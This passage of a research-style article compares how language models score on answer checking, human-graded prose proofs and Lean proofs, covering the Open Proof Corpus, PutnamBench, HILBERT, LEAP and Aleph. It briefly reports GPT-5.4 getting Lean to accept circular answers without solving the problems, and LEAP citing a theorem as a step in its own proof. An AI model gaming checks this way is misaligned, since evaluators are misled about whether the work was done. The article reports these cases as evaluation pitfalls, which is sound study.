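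The 35 points are a net figure, because the model failed in Lean on 40 problems it had proved in prose but proved five in Lean that it had failed in prose. For those five, a tactic may have supplied a step that the model got wrong in prose, or the Lean statement may have contained the answer that the model couldn't find. *FaithSieve* (2026), which is about checking prose proofs step by step with Lean, adds that a strong prover may prove a claim directly and pass over an error in the prose argument for it.

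Because of those five problems, there are two ways to calculate how much of the gap comes from invalid arguments. The formula gives 15 points out of 50, or 30%. The other way is to count individual answers: of the 51 right answers with no Lean proof, 11 (22%) rest on an invalid argument. This second calculation needs results for each problem, but most papers publish only totals.

Faulty formal statements change F even when the model stays the same. Suppose that two of the 30 accepted proofs are for weakened statements, and that three of the 40 problems lost in Lean had unprovable formal statements. The formula would count all five as part of V − F, although none of them reflects the model's skill in Lean.

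This effect can be very large if a machine translates the problems. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested it on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems. A model solved each problem several times in prose, and the researchers grouped equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. A second model translated the problem and each candidate answer into Lean, and a prover tried to prove the resulting statement.

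The most common answer was right 91% of the time, but Lean accepted a proof of some answer for only 28% of the problems, a gap of 63 points. The researchers read the accepted proofs and judged only about 43% of them faithful to the problem. The rest proved something true but irrelevant, or an identity of the form X = X. If only faithful proofs are counted, the 28% falls to about 12% and the gap grows to 79 points.

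A translation model specialized for provers raised coverage from 28% to 79%. A better translator can therefore shrink the apparent gap by about 50 points, even though the prose solutions are no sounder than before. For this reason, Bourigault and colleagues treat an answer without a proof as unresolved rather than wrong. The translator may have produced nothing usable, Lean may have rejected the statement, or the prover may have run out of time.

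### Right answers with rejected proofs

To measure A − V, people have to grade written proofs for problems that also have an answer to check. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale. First released in June 2025 and later revised, it contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems. The 13 judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of national selection for it. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect, and accepted 43%.

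One part of the collection uses problems from MathArena, a benchmark that normally checks only answers. This part has 112 problems from four American contests held in 2025: 24 from the AIME, 28 from Brown University's contest, 26 from the Harvard-MIT tournament and 34 from Stanford's. The models had to write full proofs, and the researchers kept only those with the right answer, generating new ones where necessary. The judges then marked the arguments.

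Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy. When human graders also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by about 8 points and o3's by almost 30, leaving the two roughly 20 points apart.

Dekoninck and colleagues also write that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, which could be a share of all problems or of the right answers. If it is a share of all problems, it is o3's V, and adding back the loss of almost 30 points gives an A of about 89%, so about a third of o3's right answers had an invalid proof. If it is a share of the right answers, about 40% of them had an invalid proof, and the same loss implies an A of about 73%.

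The first reading seems more likely, because the sentence is about a chart that shows each model's accuracy beside its rate of right answers with valid proofs. The "almost 30%" could also be a share of o3's accuracy rather than percentage points, which would put A at about 85%. On any of these readings, the judges rejected the proofs behind roughly 30% to 40% of o3's right answers.

Some rejected proofs contain no unsound reasoning. The judges had to reject a proof that generalized from a pattern without proving that the pattern holds, which is a real flaw. But they also had to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, or that left out long algebra after describing the method. A model may have worked out such a step correctly and not written it down. The models had been prompted not to skip steps, so the judges assumed that a model couldn't justify any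 step it skipped.

In 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the whole collection, the model said it couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of them. Such a solution earns no credit toward V, but admitting a gap isn't a reasoning error. Even so, o3 gave an incorrect proof more often than it admitted failure.

In other ways the marking was lenient. A proof passed if it would have earned at least 5 of the usual 7 olympiad points, so it could contain a small calculation error or omit an easy case. Lean would reject a proof with either fault. V therefore includes some arguments that aren't completely valid, which makes A − V smaller and V − F larger than under a stricter standard.

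Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge makes an error with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5%.

Grading error could account for most of Gemini's loss but little of o3's. Suppose judges wrongly reject 5% of valid proofs and wrongly accept 5% of invalid ones. If they reject 8% of the proofs behind Gemini's right answers, only about 3% of all those proofs are invalid, since 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 97% is about 8%. If they reject 33% of o3's, about 31% are invalid.

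However, most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so wrong acceptances are more common than wrong rejections. Gemini's true loss may therefore be slightly more than 8 points. With only 112 problems, the 8-point estimate also has a margin of error of about 5 points.

A − V also depends on the problems. Invalid proofs were more common on the harder MathArena problems and most common in geometry. Even the contests in this subset are mostly at high-school level, so A − V could be much larger on harder questions whose answers are easy to guess.

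### Prose and Lean on the same Putnam problems

For V − F, Dekoninck and colleagues used 114 problems from PutnamBench. When a problem asked for an answer, they added the official answer to the prose version, because provers usually receive it in the Lean statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with valid proofs for almost 83% of the problems. The judges graded 564 proofs in this part of the collection, about five per problem, so each model apparently had one graded attempt at each.

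The first version of the study compared this with the success rate of the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2, less than 8%, and concluded that Gemini solved 11 times as many problems. But the prover's rate was for all of PutnamBench. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs for 49 of 658 problems (7.4%) with up to 1,024 attempts at each, and for 22 problems with 32 attempts.

The revised version of *The Open Proof Corpus*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares Gemini with a different prover, Goedel-Prover-V2. The researchers used per-problem results from the prover's developers to calculate its score on the same 114 problems, which was under 19%. They don't state how many attempts it had. Together, the change of prover and the use of the same problems reduced the ratio from about 11 to a little over 4.

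Both figures now cover the same problems, so we can work out how many problems without a Lean proof must have an accepted prose proof. Out of every 100 problems, about 83 have an accepted prose proof and at most 19 have a Lean proof, which leaves 81 without one. Even if all 19 problems with a Lean proof also have an accepted prose proof, the other 64 accepted prose proofs must be for problems without a Lean proof. So for at least 64 of those 81 problems, or 79%, a language model had written a prose proof that a judge accepted.

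This is a minimum. If Goedel-Prover proved some problems that Gemini failed in prose, the share is higher.

Grading errors don't change this much. Suppose the judges never reject a valid proof but overlook the error in a share m of the invalid ones. They rejected 57% of the whole collection. Two judges disagree when the first rejects a proof and the second accepts it, or the other way round, so they disagree on 2 × 57% × m of the proofs. If the double-marked proofs were typical, this equals 9.6%, and m is about 8%. Of the 83 accepted proofs in every 100, about 81 would then be valid. (This assumes that the judges did as well on Putnam proofs, and it can't detect an error that both judges missed.)

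An F of 19% is very weak evidence about whether language models could find valid arguments for these problems. It is better evidence about Goedel-Prover-V2, because the two scores come from different systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large general-purpose model, while Goedel-Prover-V2 is much more specialized and may not have found the arguments that Gemini found. The 64-point gap therefore includes a difference in mathematical ability as well as trouble with Lean.

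Memorization may also have helped Gemini, since a model can write a valid proof by recalling a published Putnam solution instead of working out the argument. The researchers looked for signs of this elsewhere in their collection and found that models did better on lesser-known contests than on the USAMO and the IMO shortlist, which suggests that difficulty mattered more than familiarity. They didn't make that comparison for the Putnam problems.

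The two results for Gemini, 8 points for invalid arguments and 64 for the loss in Lean, can't be added to show that about a ninth of the gap comes from unsound reasoning. V cancels out of the formula only if it is the same in both terms. The 8 points come from short-answer contests for high-school students, and the 64 from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, on problems where Gemini already had the answers. There is also no A for those Putnam problems, so the total gap on them can't be calculated.

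### Model graders

Human grading is expensive, so a larger study would probably need models to grade some of the proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues tested how well models agree with human judges on 293 proofs, mostly of high-school olympiad problems. GPT-5's majority verdict over five tries matched the human label on 90.8% of them, about as often as two judges agreed with each other.

GPT-5 did worse on 560 proofs from the Putnam contest, matching 84.0% of the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement fell from 88.1% to 76.7%. If a grader accepts 16% of the invalid proofs and rejects 16% of the valid ones, a true V of 90% appears as about 77%, and a true V of 20% appears as about 30%. These errors would be enough to distort a comparison between models, and a grader that errs more often in one direction would distort it more.

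Models are also poor at judging their own proofs. For example, o3 judged only 76.9% of its own proofs correctly. A study that measures V with the same model that wrote the proofs could therefore miss the errors it is meant to count.

### Fifteen AIME problems

Ren and colleagues compared A with F directly. They chose 15 number theory and algebra problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, leaving out geometry, combinatorics and counting because these can be awkward to state in Lean. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, answered 8 of them correctly, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 6 in Lean. They conclude that the gap between informal and formal reasoning is "substantially narrowing".

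The difference is only two problems, or 13 points, but the conditions weren't equal. For each problem, the prose answer was the most common of 16 samples, while the prover had 512 attempts and needed only one success. With 32 attempts it proved four problems. The prover also received the correct answers in the Lean statements. Its training started from a version of DeepSeek-V3, but it had a great deal of further training on formal proofs.

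How much the answer helps depends on the problem. The first problem of the first AIME contest of 2025, which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved, asks for the sum of all whole-number bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. It is also larger than 16, so it is 28 or 56. The bases are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70. A prover that already knows the answer is 70 still has to find both bases and rule out all others.

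For other problems, being given the answer removes most of the difficulty. Guessing a formula for the nth term of a sequence may take insight, for example, even if a routine induction then proves it. A model could fail such a problem in prose and still prove it in Lean because the Lean statement includes the formula.

Although the totals are close, the sets of problems solved may also differ widely. With 8 right answers and 6 Lean proofs among 15 problems, the two sets could share between zero and six problems, which would leave between two and eight right answers without a Lean proof. We can't tell from the totals whether the reasoning behind any of the eight right answers was valid, because nobody graded it.

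### Making the prover find the answer

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, removed this advantage by requiring the prover to find the answer as well as prove it. They used the 346 PutnamBench problems that ask for an answer and 75 problems from 2026 contests, which took place after the tested models' training cutoffs. A language model translated the 75 problems into Lean, and the researchers checked the translations by hand.

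They then had to decide what counts as an answer. One of their examples, from the 2026 AIME, concerns an isosceles triangle ABC with AB = BC, where I is the center of the circle that touches all three sides. The perimeters of triangles ABC and AIC are in the ratio 125 to 6, and all side lengths of both triangles are whole numbers. The task is to find the smallest possible length of AB.

The answer is 245. Triangle ABC has sides 245, 245 and 10, and triangle AIC has sides 10, 7 and 7, so the perimeters are 500 and 24. But Lean also accepts a circular answer, "the smallest number with the required property".

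To exclude such answers, the researchers gave each problem a list of permitted symbols, and a program checks that the answer uses no others. An AIME answer must be a plain number, but a Putnam answer may also use functions and constants from university mathematics.

Lean accepted 142 of GPT-5.4's solutions to the Putnam problems, but 134 of them had answers that failed this check. The model had found a way to get Lean to accept a solution without solving the problem. Without the check, its F would have been 41% instead of 2.3%. The table shows its results with the check.

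| GPT-5.4 | PutnamBench problems with an answer (346) | 2026 contest problems (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no proof required | 290 (83.8%) | 58 (77.3%) |
| Answer and Lean proof, four attempts | 8 (2.3%) | 7 (9.3%) |
| Answer and Lean proof, 32 attempts | not tested | 13 (17.3%) |

In each Lean attempt, GPT-5.4 could submit up to three versions of its proof, using Lean's error messages to correct them. This comparison is better matched than the AIME one because the same model worked on the same problems and had to find the answer both times. A − F is about 82 points on the Putnam problems and 60 on the 2026 problems with 32 attempts.

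Proving the answers was clearly a bigger obstacle than finding them. In the researchers' own system, GPT-5.4 runs small computer searches and then proposes an answer, which Goedel-Prover-V2 tries to prove. The system found 303 right answers to the Putnam problems but proved only 17 in Lean, with 32 attempts at each problem.

Nobody graded prose proofs for these problems, so the size of V is unknown. It can't be assumed to be close to A, because a search can find the right answer without proving it. The searches raised GPT-5.4's right answers from 290 to 303 on the Putnam problems and from 58 to 68 on the 2026 ones. A search can sometimes amount to a proof. In the triangle problem, only finitely many triangles have AB below 245, so a correct program could check them all. But if a problem asks about every whole number n, checking the first thousand gives a good guess but doesn't prove the answer.

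The earlier results on rejected proofs give a rough estimate of A − V for the 2026 problems, which come from similar contests. GPT-5.4 answered 77% of these problems correctly. If judges rejected about 8% of the proofs behind those answers, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, A − V would be about 6 points. If they rejected 40%, o3's highest rate, it would be about 31 points. Unsound or incomplete arguments would then explain between a tenth and a half of the 60-point gap.

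This is a guess about one model based on grades given to two others, and GPT-5.4 is newer than both. Still, it suggests that the loss between prose and Lean was at least as large as the loss from bad arguments, and probably larger. If a model's Lean improves while its prose reasoning stays the same, F approaches V and invalid arguments make up more of the remaining gap. This balance can change quickly. The best provers now solve nearly all of PutnamBench when given the answers, so the large V − F found there in 2025 no longer describes them.

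### What a fair comparison needs

As of October 2026, no known study measures A, V and F together for one model on one set of problems. Pu and colleagues came close by measuring V and F for the same models on the same theorems in analysis, but those theorems have no answers to check. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Scores | Same model? | Same problems? | Attempts | Same information about the answer? |
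|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues, MathArena | A and V | Yes | Yes | Judges marked solutions with right answers, some generated after retries | Yes |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, PutnamBench | V and F | No | Yes | Apparently one in prose, an unstated number in Lean | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues, AIME | A and F | No | Yes | 16 in prose, up to 512 in Lean | No, only the prover had it |
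| Sun and colleagues | A and F | Yes | Yes | 4 or 32 in Lean | Yes, withheld both times |
| Pu and colleagues | V and F | Yes | Yes | One in prose, up to 32 in Lean | Yes, there is no answer |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, says that comparisons across generations of models must account for training data, prompting, tools, computation, and whether a model has already seen the problems. These columns don't cover those conditions. For example, if a model can run Python for its answers but not for its proofs, part of A − F comes from Python.

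The number of attempts is the hardest condition to match, because repeated attempts affect the three scores differently. Lean can pick out a single success among hundreds of attempts. For answers, researchers often take a majority vote, which can fail even when several attempts are right. For prose proofs, someone has to read every attempt or trust a model to choose one. The simplest solution is to report the average single-attempt success rate for all three scores, and to report F with many attempts separately.

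A study could meet these conditions by carefully reviewing the Lean statements of the 346 Putnam problems that ask for an answer, then using those problems along with new contest problems to check for memorization. The model would receive each problem without its answer. In each attempt, it would give an answer, write a full proof in prose, and then prove in Lean that its own answer is correct. Pu and colleagues found that models mostly work in this order anyway, developing an informal proof before translating it. Yousefzadeh and colleagues similarly collected prose and Lean together for their olympiad lemmas, which had no separate answers.

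Human judges would mark the prose without knowing whether Lean had accepted the proof. They would record false steps, missing steps and admitted gaps separately, so that A − V wouldn't count terse solutions as unsound. A second judge would mark a sample to measure grading errors on these problems.

Each attempt would then belong in one of the six cells of the table in the worked example. The cell for wrong answers with accepted proofs should be empty, because Lean can't accept a proof that a wrong answer is right unless the formal statement or the reference answer is faulty or the model has found a circular answer. Any attempt in that cell would therefore point to a problem with the test itself.

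The largest cell would probably contain valid prose proofs without an accepted Lean proof. The model could retry these in Lean with access to error messages and its own prose proof, much as Kung and colleagues supplied correct proofs in their experiment. If it then succeeds, the first failure came from writing Lean rather than the mathematics. If it keeps failing at the same step, a Lean expert could try to formalize that step to check whether the judges overlooked a gap.

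With four attempts at each of the 346 problems, the judges would have 1,384 proofs to mark, about a quarter of the number in the Open Proof Corpus.

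## What it shows that provers now solve nearly all of PutnamBench

In July 2024, language models could prove almost none of the problems in PutnamBench. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each of the 640 problems in Lean, and it proved one. Together, all the methods they tried proved less than 1% of the collection. In August 2026, a company reported Lean proofs for every problem.

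If models had valid arguments in 2025 that they couldn't write in Lean, formal scores should have caught up with prose scores as systems got better at Lean. They did catch up, but the newer systems also had stronger models and far larger budgets.

### The scores

The first specialized provers did little better than GPT-4o. In a comparison compiled by Varambally and colleagues, one of these provers, STP, proved 8 problems with 3,200 attempts at each, while the researchers' own system, HILBERT, proved 462. The latest results are from Aleph, a prover built by Logical Intelligence, a company that wants to verify software and chip designs. The company's own report, *Aleph prover* (2026), gives the full score.

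| Date | System | Problems proved in Lean | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| 2025 | STP | 8 of 644 | 3,200 attempts |
| 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 86 of 644 | 184 attempts, with self-correction |
| September 2025 | HILBERT | 462 of 660 | several runs, cost not tracked |
| Late 2025 | Aleph, first run | 500 of 660 | $100 limit |
| Late 2025 | Aleph, second run | 637 of 672 | $300 limit |
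| January 2026 | Aleph, third run | 668 of 672 | $1,000 limit |
| August 2026 | Aleph, final run | 672 of 672 | a further $500 limit |

Each later Aleph run attempted only the problems still unsolved, and the table gives running totals. The best score by any other system in January 2026 was 581.

Aleph took about six hours and $74 per problem on average. The cheapest proof cost 9 cents and the most expensive $1,469. These figures include failed attempts, but for problems whose formal statements Logical Intelligence corrected, they exclude everything spent before the correction. Based on the totals the company published in January and August, the last four problems cost about $4,300 together.

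Aleph's formal pass rate (F) is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. It was about 75% with a limit of $100 and 95% after the second run, though the company may also have improved the system between runs.

Tsoukalas and colleagues keep an official leaderboard and say they include results that come with a paper or preprint describing the method. Logical Intelligence says that Aleph ranks first and that the full results went to the leaderboard's maintainers for verification on 25 August and appeared the same day. Aleph isn't publicly available, so outsiders can't rerun it, but anyone with the proof files can check them in Lean.

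Aleph didn't prove all 672 statements as they originally stood. It also had the problems in English, and in 28 cases it found that the Lean version didn't match the English and proposed a correction. The company's staff checked each correction, and the official dataset now includes all of them. In another account of the project, Logical Intelligence says Aleph found counterexamples to 15 of the statements. Those 15 were impossible to prove, so no prover could have scored above 657 on the uncorrected collection.

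The corrections hardly affect the comparison with older systems, since 28 problems are only about 4% of the collection. With the corrections, the 100% score means that every statement has a proof, so none of them can be false. Some could still be weaker than the original problems.

Provers had already solved nearly all of MiniF2F. On its 244 test problems, STP proved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem. HILBERT reached 99.2% in September 2025, missing two problems, and Seed-Prover reached 99.6%. Neither MiniF2F nor PutnamBench can now separate the best provers.

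### How an agentic prover works

HILBERT and Aleph are *agentic provers*, systems that write a proof over many rounds, using Lean's error messages and splitting the theorem into lemmas. HILBERT's best version combines Gemini 2.5 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2-32B.

Varambally and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem from the 2002 AMC 12B contest. The task in miniF2F is to prove that if n is a positive integer and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number, then n = 42. The specialized prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B had failed to prove this in more than 8,000 attempts.

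HILBERT first asks Goedel-Prover for four complete proofs and stops if Lean accepts one. Otherwise Gemini searches mathlib for useful theorems and writes a detailed informal proof, which for this problem might go as follows. The sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n), so 42n divides 41n + 42. The quotient k can't be 0, and it can't be 2 or more, because 84n is already larger than 41n + 42. So k = 1, which gives 42n = 41n + 42 and n = 42.

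Gemini then turns its informal proof into a *sketch* in Lean. Here is one adapted from HILBERT's finished proof:

```
theorem amc12b_2002_p4 (n : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < n)
    (h₁ : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ).den = 1) : n = 42 := by
  have sum_is_frac :
      (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ) = (41*n + 42) / (42*n) := by
    sorry
  have divides : 42*n ∣ 41*n + 42 := by
    sorry
  have k_is_one : ∀ k : ℕ, 41*n + 42 = k * (42*n) → k = 1 := by
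    sorry
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := divides
  have k1 := k_is_one k (by rw [hk]; ring)
  rw [k1] at hk
  omega
```

`h₁` is the hypothesis that the sum has denominator 1 in lowest terms. Each `have` introduces a lemma, with `sorry` in place of its proof. The last four lines derive n = 42 from the lemmas, and Lean checks them before the lemmas are proved. If Lean reports an error, Gemini revises the sketch. Once Lean accepts the sketch, only the lemmas remain to be proved.

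Gemini rewrites each lemma as a separate theorem, and Lean checks that the pieces still fit together. Goedel-Prover then makes four attempts at each lemma. If they all fail, Gemini judges whether the lemma is true and has all the conditions it needs. If not, the system returns to the sketch with an explanation of the fault.

If Gemini finds no problem with the lemma, it tries to write a short Lean proof itself, revising it in response to error messages and looking up theorems whose names it got wrong. If that fails too, HILBERT treats the lemma as a new theorem and splits it further, up to five levels deep. On miniF2F, two levels of splitting raised the score from 75% to 98.4%.

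LEAP, Kung and colleagues' system, works similarly but uses only a general-purpose model. It stores lemmas in a shared graph, so it can reuse a lemma proved for one plan in another. The model also reviews each proposed split, because Lean can check that the lemmas imply the theorem but not that they are easier to prove.

LEAP proved Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam within two runs with this review, but failed in all eight runs without it. In one failed attempt, it unfolded some definitions to get a new lemma, then folded them up again and proposed the original theorem as a step in its own proof. Lean accepted this step because any theorem implies itself.

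### One model, very different scores

Kung and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and as part of several agentic provers. On its own, the model made 128 attempts at each problem without seeing error messages. HILBERT, LEAP and a version of Numina-Lean-Agent adapted to use only Gemini each had two full runs per problem. The table also includes a version of LEAP that can't share lemmas between plans.

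| How Gemini 3.1 Pro worked | Putnam 2025 | Lean-IMO-Bench, Basic | Lean-IMO-Bench, Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 of 12 | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| In HILBERT, with Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 4 of 12 | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| In Numina-Lean-Agent | not reported | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| In LEAP, without shared lemmas | not reported | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| In LEAP | 12 of 12 | 83.3% | 56.7% |

The model's training was the same in every row, but the 0 and the 12 are correct scores for different systems. F therefore can't measure how well Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons unless we also say what the model could do between its first idea and its final proof.

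Some of the improvement comes from checking lemmas separately. Suppose a proof needs 18 lemmas, which is Aleph's average, and a model gets each one right half of the time. The chance of getting all 18 right in one attempt is (1/2)¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000, so 128 attempts at the whole proof will almost certainly fail. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model needs an average of two attempts per lemma, or 36 in total. Even a model that gets 90% of lemmas right would write the whole proof correctly in one attempt only about 15% of the time.

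This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model already knows how to split the theorem. Still, it shows that a fairly capable model can score zero without feedback, and that a model can get a perfect score with feedback even if it gets half its lemmas wrong.

LEAP proved every algebra and number theory problem in both sets, and its remaining failures were in geometry and combinatorics. All five of its failures on the Basic set were in geometry, where Lean lacks a suitable library. On the Advanced set, it missed seven geometry problems and six combinatorics problems. The geometry failures probably reflect Lean's limits more than Gemini's. The combinatorics failures are harder to judge, since LEAP proved all eight combinatorics problems in the Basic set.

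### What happened to the gap

In its January report, Logical Intelligence wrote that 99.4% "essentially closes the question" of the difference between prose and Lean on PutnamBench. This is true in one sense, because all of the problems now have Lean proofs. In 2025, it was reasonable to suspect that many of them were impractical to prove in Lean. Now an old failure on one of them can't be blamed on Lean or mathlib being unable to handle it.

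These scores don't show that models now reason as well in Lean as in prose. Human judges accepted about 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's prose proofs in a sample of Putnam problems, apparently with one attempt each. Aleph solved 668 problems using GPT-5.2, a later model, and called Lean between 4 and 37,061 times per problem. The two results therefore differ in model and hugely in effort, as well as in whether the proofs were written in Lean or prose.

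HILBERT gives a better comparison because it uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model whose prose the judges marked. Goedel-Prover alone proved under 19% of the same sample. With Gemini doing the planning, HILBERT proved 70% of the whole collection. The samples aren't identical, and HILBERT had several tries, but most of the gap disappeared without a model newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test with one run per problem, HILBERT still proved 55.9%.

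So Gemini could solve many of the problems that Goedel-Prover failed in 2025, at least with Lean's feedback on its errors. This supports the view that low formal scores understated models' mathematical ability. But some of HILBERT's revisions may have corrected mathematical errors, so we can't treat the 70% as the share of problems for which Gemini's first argument was valid.

HILBERT needed a strong planner as well as a prover skilled in Lean. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the planner and kept everything else the same, HILBERT proved only 13.3% of the problems, about as many as its Lean specialist, Goedel-Prover, proved alone. The planner has to come up with mathematical ideas and express them as a working sketch, and it's unclear which of these gpt-oss-120b couldn't do.

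Memorization of published solutions is another possible explanation, since the Putnam problems used to test HILBERT date from 1962 to 2024. Aleph was given the problems in English as well as in Lean, which may have made them easier to recognize. Memorization would also raise scores on prose proofs, so it can't by itself explain why formal scores caught up. But it could make both scores overestimate performance on new problems.

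The 2025 Putnam gives some evidence against a large effect. AxiomProver received the problems from an official proctor during the exam on 6 December 2025 and, according to Axiom, solved eight of the twelve before the exam ended, when no solutions had yet been published. It solved the other four in the following days. The median score among human contestants that year was 2 out of 120.

LEAP attempted the same problems later, when Gemini 3.1 Pro might have seen solutions in training. But Gemini without LEAP could also have drawn on any solutions it remembered, and it proved none of the problems.

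HILBERT's result on these problems is less reassuring. It proved only four of the twelve in two runs, compared with 55.9% of the older problems in single runs. If its chance of proving each new problem were also 55.9% per run, it would score four or lower about one time in ten with a single run, and less often with two. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the older problems were easier for it, whether because of published solutions or for some other reason.

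Results on contest problems also don't carry over to every subject. Models that write Lean without feedback still prove fewer than a fifth of textbook theorems in analysis. Lean's website hosts a newer benchmark, lean-eval, which collects problems that are hard to formalize and preferably have a published informal proof. Since the mathematics is usually known already, low scores there would be easier to attribute to difficulty with formalization than low scores on PutnamBench were.

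### Were HILBERT's plans false?

An agentic prover writes its plan before it proves anything, so we could learn how often a model's reasoning is unsound by counting its false plans. Varambally and colleagues came close to doing this when they logged every call to a model or to Lean and recorded the last step HILBERT reached when it failed to solve a PutnamBench problem.

| Last step before failure | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | With gpt-oss-120b |
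|---|---|---|
| Writing a usable sketch | 79 (27%) | 497 (87%) |
| Fitting the lemmas back into the sketch | 81 (28%) | 68 (12%) |
| Proving a lemma | 130 (45%) | 6 (1%) |
| Total | 290 | 571 |

The table doesn't show whether the plans were false. A sketch can fail because Gemini misspelled a theorem's name or because it kept proposing lemmas that it then rejected as false. A lemma can go unproved because it's hard, because the Lean is awkward, or because it's false and Gemini's check missed that. Only the failures in the middle row look like mainly Lean problems, since at that stage the system just replaces each `sorry` with a reference to the matching lemma.

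False mathematics may or may not have played a part in the other 209 of Gemini's 290 failures. The table also leaves out the successful runs, in which HILBERT may have discarded several false plans before finding the one that worked.

Whenever Goedel-Prover fails on a lemma, Gemini has to label the lemma correct or incorrect, so the researchers could also count these labels in the logs. The labels aren't proof, but a prover could check some of them by trying to prove, in Lean, the negation of each lemma labeled incorrect. Each success would be machine-checked proof of an error in the plan.

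Some of those errors would be mistakes in the Lean code rather than in the mathematics. Varambally and colleagues mention Lean's subtraction of natural numbers as a common cause, and a lemma that is false in Lean for this reason may be true in ordinary mathematics. A person would have to read the refuted lemmas to tell the two kinds of error apart.

### A valid proof from an unreliable process

Because F only records the finished proof, provers that work very differently can get the same score. For example, two imaginary provers can each make up to 2,000 attempts at a problem. One is careful and the other guesses a lot. For simplicity, each prover's chance of success is the same on every attempt and every problem.

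| | Careful prover | Guessing prover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt is valid | 90% | 0.5% |
| Average invalid attempts before a valid one | 0.1 | 199 |
| Problems proved within 2,000 attempts | 100% | practically 100% |
| Problems proved at the first attempt | 90% | 0.5% |

The two provers would tie for first on a leaderboard. But if someone asked each for a single argument and couldn't check it, the careful prover would usually be right, while the guessing prover almost never would be.

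This difference doesn't matter to an engineer who only needs a proof that a program is safe and can throw away the 199 failed attempts. Logical Intelligence built Aleph for this kind of work, where it makes sense to judge it by its output.

Pure guessing couldn't produce proofs like Aleph's, which average 924 lines, so a near-perfect F shows real mathematical ability. But F doesn't measure how many invalid arguments the system rated as highly as its valid proofs.

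We can't tell from the published effort figures which kind of prover Aleph is. It called Lean 2,538 times per problem on average, but many of those calls may have checked a fragment of a proof or the name of a lemma, so the count doesn't measure how many reasoning errors Aleph made. A careful mathematician who was new to Lean would also need many calls.

An inelegant proof isn't a sign of unsound reasoning either, since checking every case is a valid way to prove a theorem. For Problem B4 of the 2025 Putnam, one of Axiom's mathematicians had a proof that fits in a picture, while AxiomProver wrote 1,061 lines of what the company calls tedious bookkeeping.

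### Measuring the process

The most direct measure of valid reasoning is how often a prover's first complete argument is valid, before Lean has rejected anything. HILBERT and LEAP both write informal proofs before they write Lean, so human judges could grade the first informal proof for each problem.

LEAP's run on the 2025 Putnam would be a good place to start, because its F of 100% doesn't show how many of its first informal proofs were valid. If ten of the twelve were, then Gemini's score of zero on its own was mostly due to difficulty with Lean. If only three were, the system must have found most of the correct mathematics later by trying and revising.

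For this purpose, a first attempt should be one written argument, produced without any feedback. Developers count attempts differently. HILBERT's test with one attempt per problem took a median of 817 language model calls for each successful proof. In a discussion that includes Xue and Zhu (2026), Lean users likewise argue that the k in pass@k no longer has a clear meaning once a model can call Lean as a tool.

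Developers could also report the share of proposed lemmas that are true, false or undecided. This would take little extra work, since provers already generate lemmas and many of them can be settled in Lean. It would also distinguish a prover that chooses lemmas carefully from one that guesses, even when both have perfect scores, provided that readers exclude lemmas that are false only because of Lean's conventions.

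A curve of F against budget would also help, though it measures something slightly different. A prover that solves most problems in its first few attempts can't be relying on thousands of failures. One that needs thousands of attempts might be reasoning badly or struggling with Lean, and someone would have to read a sample of its rejected proofs to find out which.

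## Whether a formal statement can be shown to match its problem

The provers that solve nearly all of PutnamBench start from formal statements that people wrote. Olympiad contestants get the problems in ordinary language, so a system that competes on the same terms has to write the formal statement itself. If it misreads the problem and formalizes a different one, Lean will still accept a correct proof of that statement.

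Ospanov and colleagues built a system from published parts and ran it on miniF2F. An *autoformalizer*, a model trained to translate prose into Lean, produced up to 128 translations of each problem. A prover then made 32 attempts to prove the translated statement, and the researchers compared the proved theorem with the original problem. Earlier papers had reported an accuracy of 97% for the best autoformalizer and 69% for a prover. If both figures had applied here and the errors were independent, the system would have solved about 67% of the problems, but it solved about 36%.

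### A corrected miniF2F

Part of the trouble was that the Lean statement didn't match the prose in more than half of the benchmark's 488 problems. The researchers corrected over 300 Lean statements, including the 16 unprovable ones, and wrote a formal proof for every problem. They call the result miniF2F-v2.

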